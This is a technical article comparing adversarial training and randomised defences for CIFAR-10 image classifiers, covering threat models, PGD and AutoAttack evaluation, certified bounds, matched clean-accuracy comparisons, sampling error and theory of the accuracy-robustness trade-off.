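# Adversarial training and randomised defences on CIFAR-10: clean accuracy at equal robustness

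## The two kinds of defence and how their accuracy is measured

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A network that classifies nearly every ordinary picture correctly can still fail on almost all of them once someone deliberately makes small changes to the pixels. Adversarial training and randomised defences are two families of methods that try to keep classifications correct under such changes. Both usually lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, so a comparison has to measure how much accuracy each one loses for the same protection.

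An altered picture of this kind is called an *adversarial example*. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that correctly identifies a panda in one photograph but gives a different answer for a second image that looks the same to a human. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). The changes they found were imperceptible, and an attacker has to compute them rather than pick them at random.

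Much of the research on defences uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, sets aside 50,000 of them for training and 10,000 for testing, so one percentage point of test accuracy is 100 images. The test set has exactly 1,000 images per class. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, for a total of 3,072 numbers per image. Researchers usually divide these numbers by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1.

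### What the attacker may change

No classifier could withstand an attacker who was free to paste a truck over the frog. A test therefore needs what Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call a threat model: a statement of the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goal here is any wrong answer at all. The capability is a perturbation budget, a limit on the size of the change, and there are two common ways to measure that size. If $\delta$ is the list of 3,072 differences between the altered image and the original, then

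$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of defended classifiers, sets the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. Both values come from earlier work, which chose them so that the picture's true class should stay the same.

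An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each of the 3,072 values up or down by as much as 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the range. The L2 budget of 0.5 limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Within it, the attacker can move every value by about 2.3 steps, 254 values by 8 steps, or a single value by half its range. Moving every value by 8 steps gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget, while moving one value by half its range stays within the L2 budget but exceeds the L-infinity one. Because each budget allows changes that the other doesn't, a robustness figure under one cannot stand in for a figure under the other.

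Both budgets are artificial. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly, since a real attacker has no reason to respect them. But they argue that a classifier that fails even under these limits will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

### Counting correct answers

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack within a stated budget.

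If a network classifies 94 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack then finds an allowed change that fools it on 23 of those 94, 71 remain correct. Its clean accuracy is 94% and its robust accuracy is 71%. Both figures are shares of all 100 images, so the six that the network misclassified from the start lower both. Some papers give an attack success rate instead. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) defines this as the share of correctly classified images that the attack fools, which here is 23 out of 94, or 24.5%. Subtracting that from 100% would give 75.5% and overstate the robust accuracy by 4.5 percentage points.

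### How the attacks work

The standard tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training a network means adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. PGD leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image so as to raise the loss. In the L-infinity form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used, one step is

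$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\big)\right).$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ its correct class, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change to each of the 3,072 values raises the loss. The attack moves every value by $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ then moves any value outside the budget back to its limit. If a value starts at 100 and the step size is 2, four steps upward bring it to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. The attack often starts from a random point inside the budget, because different starting points can lead to different adversarial examples.

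Measured robust accuracy depends heavily on the strength of the attack. Mądry and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network, which had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, with the same budget of 8/255 each time. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a single large gradient step, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty.

PGD can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the strength of the defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace two such failures, to a badly chosen fixed step size and to the usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Their remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Its standard version consists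 of:

- APGD on cross-entropy, a form of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best image found so far;
- the same algorithm on a different loss, which compares the score of the correct class with that of a chosen wrong class and divides by the spread among the top scores, so that overconfidence no longer flattens the gradient (the attack tries nine wrong classes in turn);
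- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class, again with nine targets;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and searches at random, with up to 5,000 queries to the network per image.

The four attacks run one after another, each on the images where the earlier ones failed, and an image counts as misclassified if any attack succeeds. Croce and Hein's results for three networks show why one attack is not enough. The first network comes from Mądry and colleagues, and the other two come from Atzmon and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues. The budget for the last two was 0.031, slightly below 8/255.

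| Accuracy (%) | Mądry | Atzmon | Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.14 | 81.30 | 79.28 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 44.75 | 79.67 | 39.99 |
| APGD, targeted loss | 44.28 | 41.16 | 32.34 |
| FAB, targeted | 44.75 | 40.73 | 79.28 |
| Square Attack | 53.10 | 47.99 | 20.44 |
| All four combined | 44.04 | 40.22 | 18.50 |
| Originally reported | 47.04 | 43.17 | 52.4 |

An attack that uses only the cross-entropy loss barely lowers the Atzmon network's accuracy. FAB does not fool the Xiao network on any image, but random search lowers that network's accuracy to 20%. Across 49 non-random classifiers on several datasets, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

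Three of the four attacks need gradients, so they assume a *white-box* attacker, who knows the network's architecture, its parameters and how its defence works. The fourth, Square Attack, is *query-only*, meaning that the attacker can submit images and observe the output but cannot look inside the network. Dong and colleagues distinguish query-only attackers who see the probability of each class from those who see only the winning class. They also describe transfer attacks, in which the attacker trains a substitute network, attacks it, and uses the resulting images against the target. Attacks are weaker when the attacker knows less. Mądry and colleagues' network had 50.0% accuracy under a seven-step white-box attack, but 64.2% when the adversarial images came from an independently trained copy of it.

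Carlini and colleagues argue that white-box attackers should be the default, following the cryptographic principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its method secret. They allow small secrets that the defender can easily replace and that nobody can extract by querying. Random numbers drawn afresh for each prediction qualify as long as the attacker knows their distribution, but a single random vector added to every output does not, because the attacker could recover it by subtraction.

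### Upper and lower bounds

Strictly, a network is robust on an image only if it classifies the image correctly under every change within the budget. There are too many possible changes to check them all: even in whole steps of 1/255, a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each of 3,072 values, or about $10^{3780}$ images. Croce and colleagues note that calculating robustness exactly is NP-hard (no efficient method is known) even for networks with a single layer. An attack tries only a few of these images. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on the original image, but a better attack might succeed where another has failed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

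AutoAttack's figures are also upper bounds on robust accuracy. Next to each AutoAttack result, the RobustBench leaderboard lists the lowest robust accuracy that any evaluation has found. For the Xiao network, running two of AutoAttack's attacks with more restarts lowered the figure from 18.50% to 7.40%. Another entry, which adds a differential-equation block to an adversarially trained network, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the evaluators reused adversarial images computed on the underlying network.

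A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the answer for a given image. The share of images with both a correct answer and a certificate is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while an attack such as AutoAttack gives an upper bound. Images without a certificate may still be safe, and Croce and colleagues warn that certified figures are often far below the true value, especially for networks that were not trained for certification. The two bounds can also be close. One small network on the leaderboard has a certified robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64%, though its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

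### The two families of defence

In adversarial training, an attack such as PGD alters the training images before each parameter update, and the update lowers the network's loss on the altered images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, generated the training examples with a fast method, and the network's test error on handwritten digits fell. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 against a single gradient step at 8/255 had no resistance to PGD, and they trained against several steps instead. The trained network always gives the same answer for the same image, and a prediction takes no more computation than in an undefended network of the same design.

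A randomised defence adds randomness when the network makes a prediction. It may add noise to the image or to the network's internal values, or it may purify the image. Diffusion purification adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a generative network trained to reverse noise. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes the majority answer, which makes it possible to certify robustness. The attacker cannot predict the random draws, and a gradient computed for one draw may be misleading for the next. Dong and colleagues point out that the protection depends partly on these unreliable gradients, which an attacker can counter by averaging gradients over many draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT). The network may also classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so robust accuracy needs a modified definition,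 usually an average over runs. For these reasons Croce and colleagues exclude randomised classifiers from RobustBench, so its leaderboard cannot be used to compare the two families. The two families can also be combined by training a network adversarially and then adding noise to it.

Both kinds of defence are measured by clean accuracy, on unmodified images, and robust accuracy, under attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) averaged these over 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the L-infinity leaderboard and found 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. High clean accuracy alone does not show that a defence works, since the leaderboard's undefended reference network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. Two defended networks on the leaderboard have similar clean accuracies, 93.68% and 93.79%, but their robust accuracies are 73.71% and 0.26%.

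MixedNUTS, which blends a robust classifier with a standard one, is harder to judge than these cases. It reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, so it is 1.51 points better on ordinary images and 4.00 points worse under attack than the network at 93.68% and 73.71%. Whether it would lose less clean accuracy at equal robustness depends on how much it would keep if someone tuned it to 73.71% robust accuracy, and the leaderboard has no entry for that.

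## Choosing what to hold equal

Suppose two hypothetical networks face the same attack with a budget of 8/255. Network A has 93% clean and 58% robust accuracy, and network B has 88% and 66%. As with MixedNUTS, we can't tell from these figures which defence loses less clean accuracy at equal robustness. If someone retuned A's defence to reach 66% robust accuracy, its clean accuracy might fall to 90%, which is still above B's 88%, or it might fall to 85%.

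### Four kinds of match

The tester matched only the perturbation budget. A comparison can also match robust accuracy, clean accuracy or the resource budget, meaning the training data, training computation and inference computation that each defence uses. Each choice suits a different question, and a comparison can match several of these quantities at once.

Defences need to be compared at the same perturbation budget, and Carlini and colleagues call it meaningless to rank defences built for different norms against each other. But the size of the budget can change which defence is more accurate under attack. Dong and colleagues plotted robustness curves for eight CIFAR-10 networks, showing accuracy against either the perturbation budget or the number of attack steps or queries. Two of the networks were adversarially trained, one with Mądry and colleagues' method and one with a later method,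 TRADES. At 8/255, under an iterated gradient attack much like PGD, the TRADES network had 56.8% accuracy and the Mądry network 48.3%. The TRADES network was still more accurate at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). Dong and colleagues advise researchers to report whole curves instead of single points. *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (2024) also calls a single perturbation level inadequate and proposes one score that weights all levels equally. Neither proposal accounts for the loss of accuracy on ordinary images, where the TRADES network had 84.9% accuracy and the Mądry network 87.3%.

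Defences tested at the same perturbation budget can also use different resources. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy at 8/255 for a randomised network, compared with 71.29% for the best earlier randomised defence under the same AutoAttack protocol. It notes that the methods in its comparison table differ in architecture, test-time computation and exact attack, so the new method may not account for the entire 5.34-point lead.

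Extra training images have an effect of similar size. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) lists leaderboard figures for two networks of the same architecture from Wu and colleagues. The one trained with extra images has 60.04% robust accuracy, and the one trained without them has 56.17%.

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) gives an example of holding computation equal. MRBoost, which combines several networks, is more robust than one adversarially trained network of the same architecture, but it needs about four times the computation. A larger network with ordinary adversarial training matched MRBoost on both robustness and computation.

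The case for matching clean accuracy comes from work on randomised smoothing. Researchers there usually compare methods at the same noise level $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the noise in each copy of the image. Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, fix the clean accuracy instead. They tune the noise in training and in certification until each method reaches a chosen clean accuracy with the best robustness available there, and only then compare robustness. Their measure is the average certified radius, the perturbation size up to which a proof covers the answer, averaged over the test images, with misclassified images counting as zero. One of their CIFAR-10 comparisons, for changes measured in the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), shows how much depends on the match:

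| Noise | $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Average certified radius, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 76.40 | 0.430 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 86.40 | 0.331 |
| Uniform | 1.00 | 75.20 | 0.967 |

At equal noise, Gaussian smoothing has the larger radius, but its clean accuracy is ten points lower. Raising the uniform noise until the clean accuracies were 1.2 points apart gave uniform smoothing more than twice the radius of Gaussian smoothing. This agrees with earlier theory, which found uniform noise better for L1. For their main comparison, Nandi and colleagues repeated the procedure at seven levels of clean accuracy, from 45% to 75%.

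Holding clean accuracy equal suits a user who knows the lowest clean accuracy they can accept and wants as much protection as possible. Measuring how much clean accuracy is lost for a given level of protection requires holding robust accuracy equal.

### The matched gap

Let $D$ be a family of defences, all tested under the same perturbation budget. Write $A_D(r)$ for the highest clean accuracy that the family reaches with robust accuracy of at least $r$:

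$$A_D(r) = \max\{\,\mathrm{clean}(f) : f \in D,\ \mathrm{robust}(f) \ge r\,\}.$$

The matched gap between two families is $A_1(r) - A_2(r)$. Suppose that, among models with at least 65% robust accuracy, the highest clean accuracy is 90% for adversarially trained networks and 87% for randomised defences. The matched gap at 65% is then three percentage points in favour of adversarial training. To match resources as well, $D$ should contain only models within a stated resource budget.

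A model that is more robust than required still counts, so $A_D(r)$ cannot increase with $r$. The maximum also discards any setting that is worse than another in both clean accuracy and robustness. For example, when Nandi and colleagues increased the noise in Gaussian smoothing, robustness, again measured by average certified radius, rose to 0.527 at 60.34% clean accuracy and then fell to 0.492 at 45.90%.

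The matched gap does not depend on the undefended reference model. If the reference has clean accuracy $a_0$, the two drops in clean accuracy are $a_0 - A_1(r)$ and $a_0 - A_2(r)$, and $a_0$ cancels when we subtract them. This is convenient because several references are reasonable. Bunzel uses, among others, the best undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, at 99.50%, and undefended networks of the same architecture as each defended one, with a median of 96.00%. The choice changes the drop for a single network by several points, but it affects the difference between two networks only if each has its own reference.

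A plot of $A_D(r)$ compares different networks at a fixed perturbation budget, whereas a robustness curve, which may look similar, follows one network as the budget grows. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) makes the same distinction between an accuracy-perturbation curve and an accuracy-robustness *Pareto frontier*. The frontier consists of the models that no other model in the set equals or beats on both measures.

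Researchers have used such frontiers to judge defences. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested whether its training method, PAT, could get past the frontier of adversarially trained networks. Some PAT networks had lower clean accuracy than the adversarially trained ones, but at least one on CIFAR-10 lay beyond the frontier. *Closing the Gap* (2023), a study of attackers who can only query the model, treats clean and robust accuracy as functions of a defence parameter and finds the frontier by experiment.

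Any measured value of $A_D(r)$ is an estimate. It is too low if better tuning would have produced a better model, and too high if the attack missed perturbations that would have ruled a model out. A family that has received more tuning or weaker attacks therefore looks better in comparison than it should.

### Tracing the curve

Most defences have a setting that trades clean accuracy for robustness. Varying this setting and testing each resulting model gives a series of points on or below the trade-off curve.

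In adversarial training, one setting that trades clean accuracy against robustness is the perturbation budget. Training with a smaller budget usually preserves more clean accuracy but gives less robustness at the test budget, which stays at 8/255 for every model. Another setting is a weight in the loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into natural error, on images that the network misclassifies even without an attack, and boundary error, on images that it gets right until the attacker changes them. Their method, TRADES, adds a penalty to the loss when the network's output changes between an image and its attacked version. A heavier penalty favours robustness over clean accuracy. *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness* (2019) uses such a weight to trace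 a curve, setting it close to 0 and close to 1 to find the two ends and then linking the points between them. Its curve shows average losses, but the same procedure can be used with accuracies.

For randomised defences the usual knob is the amount of noise, in smoothing as well as in diffusion purification. Other kinds of purification have knobs too. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports three settings of one purification parameter on CIFAR-10, under an attack that substitutes approximations for gradients it cannot use directly:

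| Purification parameter | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18 | 48.17 |
| 2.5 | 88.45 | 63.35 |
| 3 | 85.68 | 69.08 |

Going from 2 to 2.5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.73 points and raises robust accuracy by 15.18. The next step lowers clean accuracy by 2.77 points but raises robust accuracy by only 5.73. Clean accuracy falls by about 0.18 points per point of robust accuracy gained on the first step and 0.48 on the second. When the trade-off changes this much along one curve, the matched gap between two families can also change with $r$, so a gap measured at 50% robust accuracy may not hold at 70%.

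### Points between two models

Models from two families rarely have exactly the same robust accuracy, and training more of them until they do takes a lot of compute. Choosing randomly between two existing models can reach any point on the straight line between them without further training. Each prediction uses a fresh draw, which selects the first model with probability $\lambda$ and the second with probability $1-\lambda$. The attacker knows both models and $\lambda$ but not the outcome of the draw.

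Let the clean accuracies be $a_1$ and $a_2$ and the robust accuracies $r_1$ and $r_2$. The combination's expected accuracy on unmodified images is $\lambda a_1 + (1-\lambda)a_2$, which lies exactly on the line.

Under attack, consider a single image. Let $c_i(\delta)$ be 1 if model $i$ classifies the image correctly after the change $\delta$, and 0 if it does not. The attacker has to commit to one $\delta$ before the draw, so the chance of a correct answer is

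$$\min_{\delta}\big[\lambda c_1(\delta) + (1-\lambda)c_2(\delta)\big] \;\ge\; \lambda\min_{\delta} c_1(\delta) + (1-\lambda)\min_{\delta} c_2(\delta).$$

On the right-hand side, the attacker may use a different change against each model, which can only help the attacker. Averaging both sides over all images shows that the combination's robust accuracy is at least $\lambda r_1 + (1-\lambda) r_2$. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove this more generally, for any number of classifiers of any kind and any closed and bounded set of allowed changes.

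In an invented example, one model has 95% clean and 60% robust accuracy, and another has 90% and 70%. Choosing between them with equal probability gives 92.5% clean accuracy and at least 65% robust accuracy. To guarantee 67% robust accuracy, the defender chooses the first model with probability 0.3, and clean accuracy is $0.3 \times 95 + 0.7 \times 90 = 91.5\%$. A competing defence with 91% clean and 67% robust accuracy therefore has half a point less clean accuracy than the combination, although neither model alone beats it on both measures.

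The robust accuracy can be higher than the line because some images have one change that fools the first model and another that fools the second, but none that fools both. Let $q$ be the share of such images. It follows from Dbouk and Shanbhag's formula for two models that the robust accuracy exceeds the line by $\min(\lambda, 1-\lambda)\,q$. If $q$ is 8%, an even mix of the invented models would have 69% robust accuracy instead of 65%. The mix can be more robust than both models only if $q$ exceeds the difference between their robust accuracies, which is ten points here. Dbouk and Shanbhag think a large $q$ is very difficult to achieve, since changes that fool one network often fool another.

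The guarantee applies only to average accuracy over the random draws, with one attempt per image. If the attacker can keep trying and needs only one wrong answer, the combination is safe only on images where both models are robust. For models with robust accuracies of 60% and 70%, that could be as little as 30% of the test set. The proof also concerns true robust accuracies, while attacks on the separate models give only upper bounds, so the combination must be tested with its own attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag had earlier broken a published defence of this type with an attack designed for random choices between models.

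Choosing between models at random is a randomised defence, even if both models come from adversarial training. Crediting adversarial training with the 91.5% in the example would therefore make the comparison between the two families less clear. Researchers can either allow random choice in both families and say so, or use it only to fill small gaps between neighbouring models.

The line also gives only a minimum clean accuracy, which retuning may exceed. For example, the line between *PurSAMERE*'s outer two settings gives 87.19% clean accuracy at 63.35% robust accuracy, while the middle setting reaches 88.45% at the same robust accuracy.

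A deterministic alternative is to blend the outputs of the two models. *MixedNUTS* (2024) describes the basic form, a weighted average of the class probabilities of a standard and a robust network, with a weight between one half and one on the robust network. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) reports three cases in which a blend halved the robust network's error on clean images and kept 80% of its accuracy under attack. If the standard network has no robustness, a random choice between the networks can guarantee the same 80% only by using the robust network at least 80% of the time, which reduces the clean error by at most a fifth. But the inequality above does not apply to blended outputs, so their robustness has no such guarantee. A blend also runs both networks for every prediction instead of one.

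### Sampling error

A different set of test images would give a somewhat different robust accuracy. If the measured accuracy is $p$ and the test uses $n$ randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The 95% sampling margin for an accuracy near 50% is plus or minus 4.3 percentage points with 512 images and 1.0 point with 10,000. The margin for the difference between two defences tested on separate samples of 512 images is about 6.1 points. Testing both on the same images usually narrows this margin, because an unusually easy sample raises both accuracies.

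Attacks on diffusion purification need a great deal of computation, so *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* used only 512 CIFAR-10 test images. It also ran AutoAttack on adversarially trained networks with that subset. Eight of these networks scored between 0.10 points lower and 3.01 points higher on the subset than on the leaderboard, which uses the full test set. Seven of the eight scored higher, and the average difference was about 1.3 points, so the subset seems to have been slightly easier. Comparing a purification result from the subset with a leaderboard figure would therefore favour purification. Using the subset for both defences removes only the part of the error they share. Two of the networks, for example, were 3.47 points apart on the leaderboard but only 0.78 points apart on the subset.

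An error in robust accuracy also affects the matched clean accuracy. On the line between the invented models at 95/60 and 90/70, one point of robust accuracy corresponds to half a point of clean accuracy. A margin of 4.3 points in robust accuracy on 512 images therefore becomes about 2.2 points in the matched clean accuracy, compared with about 0.5 points on the full test set. Clean accuracy also has its own sampling error, which near 90% is about 2.6 points on 512 images and 0.6 points on 10,000. Even a slow defence can usually be run on all 10,000 images to measure clean accuracy, because this requires no attack.

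## Measuring what adversarial training costs in clean accuracy

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst version of each image that the perturbation budget allows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the objective as

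$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $f_\theta(x+\delta)$ is the network's output for the altered image, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images $x$ and their correct classes $y$. The attacker solves the maximisation inside the brackets, and the trainer solves the minimisation outside them.

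Each training step handles the two tasks in turn. The program takes a batch of images, often 1,024 or 2,048, and adds a small random perturbation to each. It then holds the parameters fixed and runs PGD on every image, typically for ten steps of 2/255. Finally, it holds the attacked images fixed and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss on those images. The program runs PGD afresh for the next batch because the parameters have changed. PGD doesn't necessarily find the worst perturbation, so the procedure only approximates the objective.

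Leaving the image unchanged ($\delta = 0$) is one of the allowed changes, so the loss on a clean image cannot exceed the worst-case loss. If adversarial training could bring the worst-case loss to zero on all images, including new ones, it would not reduce clean accuracy. In practice the worst-case loss stays well above zero, and the network with the lowest worst-case loss is usually not the one with the lowest clean loss.

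### Natural error and boundary error

TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, makes the conflict explicit. Every error under attack is either a natural error or a boundary error, and never both, so the two rates add up to the robust error:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is 100% minus clean accuracy, and the robust error $R_{\text{rob}}$ is 100% minus robust accuracy. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the difference $R_{\text{rob}} - R_{\text{nat}}$, which equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. A defence that lowers clean accuracy can raise robust accuracy only if its boundary error falls by more than its natural error rises.

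Neither error rate can be minimised directly by following gradients, because a count of mistakes doesn't change smoothly with the parameters. Zhang and colleagues replace each with a loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term compares the output for the clean image with the correct class. The second penalises changes in the output and does not use the correct class. The attack looks for the $x'$ that changes the output most, starting from a tiny random displacement because at $x' = x$ the two outputs agree and the gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues write the weight $\beta$ as $1/\lambda$. They prove, for problems with two classes, that a loss of this form gives an upper bound on how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error.

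Their CIFAR-10 experiment from 2019 shows what the weight does. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, at several weights and attacked it with 20 PGD steps within a budget of 0.031:

| Weight $\beta$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

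Going from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 0.24 points for each point of robust accuracy gained. Going from 1 to 5 lowered it by 0.89 points per point gained. The absolute accuracies are now only of historical interest, because these networks were trained without extra images and the attack was weaker than AutoAttack.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a larger network, WideResNet-34-10 (34 layers deep and ten times as wide as the basic design), and report an undefended accuracy of 95.29% for it. With a weight of 1, it reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, and with a weight of 6, it reached 84.92% and 56.61%. Clean accuracy was thus 6.65 points below the undefended figure in the first case and 10.37 points below it in the second. Raising the weight added 3.72 points of natural error but removed 11.19 points of boundary error, so robust accuracy rose by 7.47 points.

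### Why clean accuracy falls

Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) makes the best-known argument that it can be, using an artificial classification problem. Here is a version of that problem with convenient numbers.

Each example belongs to one of two classes, $y = -1$ or $y = +1$, and has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature equals $y$ with probability 0.95 and $-y$ otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number with mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 1, independent of the others once the class is known. The sign of a single weak feature matches the class only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has the same mean and a standard deviation of just 0.01, so its sign matches the class about 99.87% of the time.

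An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift each weak feature by $-0.06y$, which moves its mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The average of the weak features is then wrong about 99.87% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign, because a change of 0.06 can't turn $+1$ into a negative number. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the weak features has nearly perfect clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

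Combining the features differently does not avoid the problem. After the attack, the weak features of an example of class $y$ look exactly like those of an ordinary example of class $-y$. Let $a$ be the probability that the classifier predicts $y$ when the weak features look like class $-y$ but the strong feature equals $y$, and let $b$ be the same probability when the strong feature also equals $-y$. Under this attack, accuracy on class $y$ is $0.95a + 0.05b$. On unattacked examples of class $-y$, the classifier wrongly predicts $y$ with probability $0.05a + 0.95b$. The first expression is at most 19 times the second. Averaged over the two classes, robust accuracy is therefore at most 19 times the clean error for any classifier, however much data and computation went into training it. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy, for example, has at most 19% robust accuracy.

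Zhang and colleagues give a simpler example. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the class alternates between positive and negative over successive intervals, each as long as the perturbation budget. A classifier that matches the classes exactly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because the attacker can move any input into a neighbouring interval. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% natural error and 50% robust error, the lowest robust error possible.

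Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, cite an argument that a classifier could be both accurate and robust on the standard benchmark datasets because their classes are far enough apart. If any two images of different classes differ by more than twice the attacker's budget in at least one pixel value, the regions the attacker can reach from them do not overlap. A classifier that gives each region the class of the image at its centre is then right on every image, attacked or not. The condition fails in Zhang and colleagues' example, where the classes touch, and in the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, where they overlap.

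On this view, the loss of clean accuracy comes from training methods and a shortage of data. But the existence of an accurate and robust classifier doesn't mean that anyone can find it from 50,000 photographs. The classifier has to be right on images outside the training set, and the regions around the training images don't provide enough information for that.

There is some evidence of faults in training. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that robust accuracy fluctuated early in training. Late in training it fell on the test images while accuracy on the training images kept rising. To see why, they trained a very small network on artificial data, two concentric rings of points, and found that the boundary between the classes could move sharply within one pass through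 the data. Their method averages the parameters from before and after each pass, giving the earlier ones more weight as training goes on. On the rings, this steadied the boundary and improved robustness without lowering clean accuracy.

A method that penalises any difference between the network's raw scores for a clean image and its attacked version had a second fault. On the same artificial problem, it raised robustness but visibly lowered clean accuracy. A penalty on the relative sizes of the scores, rather than their absolute sizes, preserved clean accuracy. At least some of the accuracy loss in these small experiments therefore depended on the choice of penalty.

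More images of the same kind should let clean and robust accuracy rise substantially together if a shortage of data is the main cause of the loss in clean accuracy, but not if the main cause is useful but fragile features.

### What more training images change

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, tested this with labelled images of the ten classes generated by EDM, a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNet-28-10 networks with TRADES on mixtures of real and generated images. Each epoch (one round of training) used 15,000 real and 35,000 generated images, so a larger stock of generated images added variety without adding training steps. The table gives their AutoAttack results at 8/255 after 400 epochs. Its last column shows robust accuracy at the point in training where the network did best on a separate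 validation set.

| Generated images | Clean, end of training (%) | Robust, end of training (%) | Robust, best point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.59 | 45.29 | 54.37 |
| 50,000 | 85.47 | 48.85 | 55.71 |
| 200,000 | 89.48 | 59.11 | 59.91 |
| 1 million | 90.89 | 63.50 | 63.35 |
| 50 million | 91.15 | 64.51 | 64.53 |

Clean and robust accuracy rose together. Without generated images the network overfitted badly, and stopping it early saved nine points of robust accuracy. Training with 50 million generated images added about ten points over the early-stopped network. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone were not near any limit that fragile features may set.

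Almost all of the gain came from the first million images. Wang and colleagues think the network was too small to use more.

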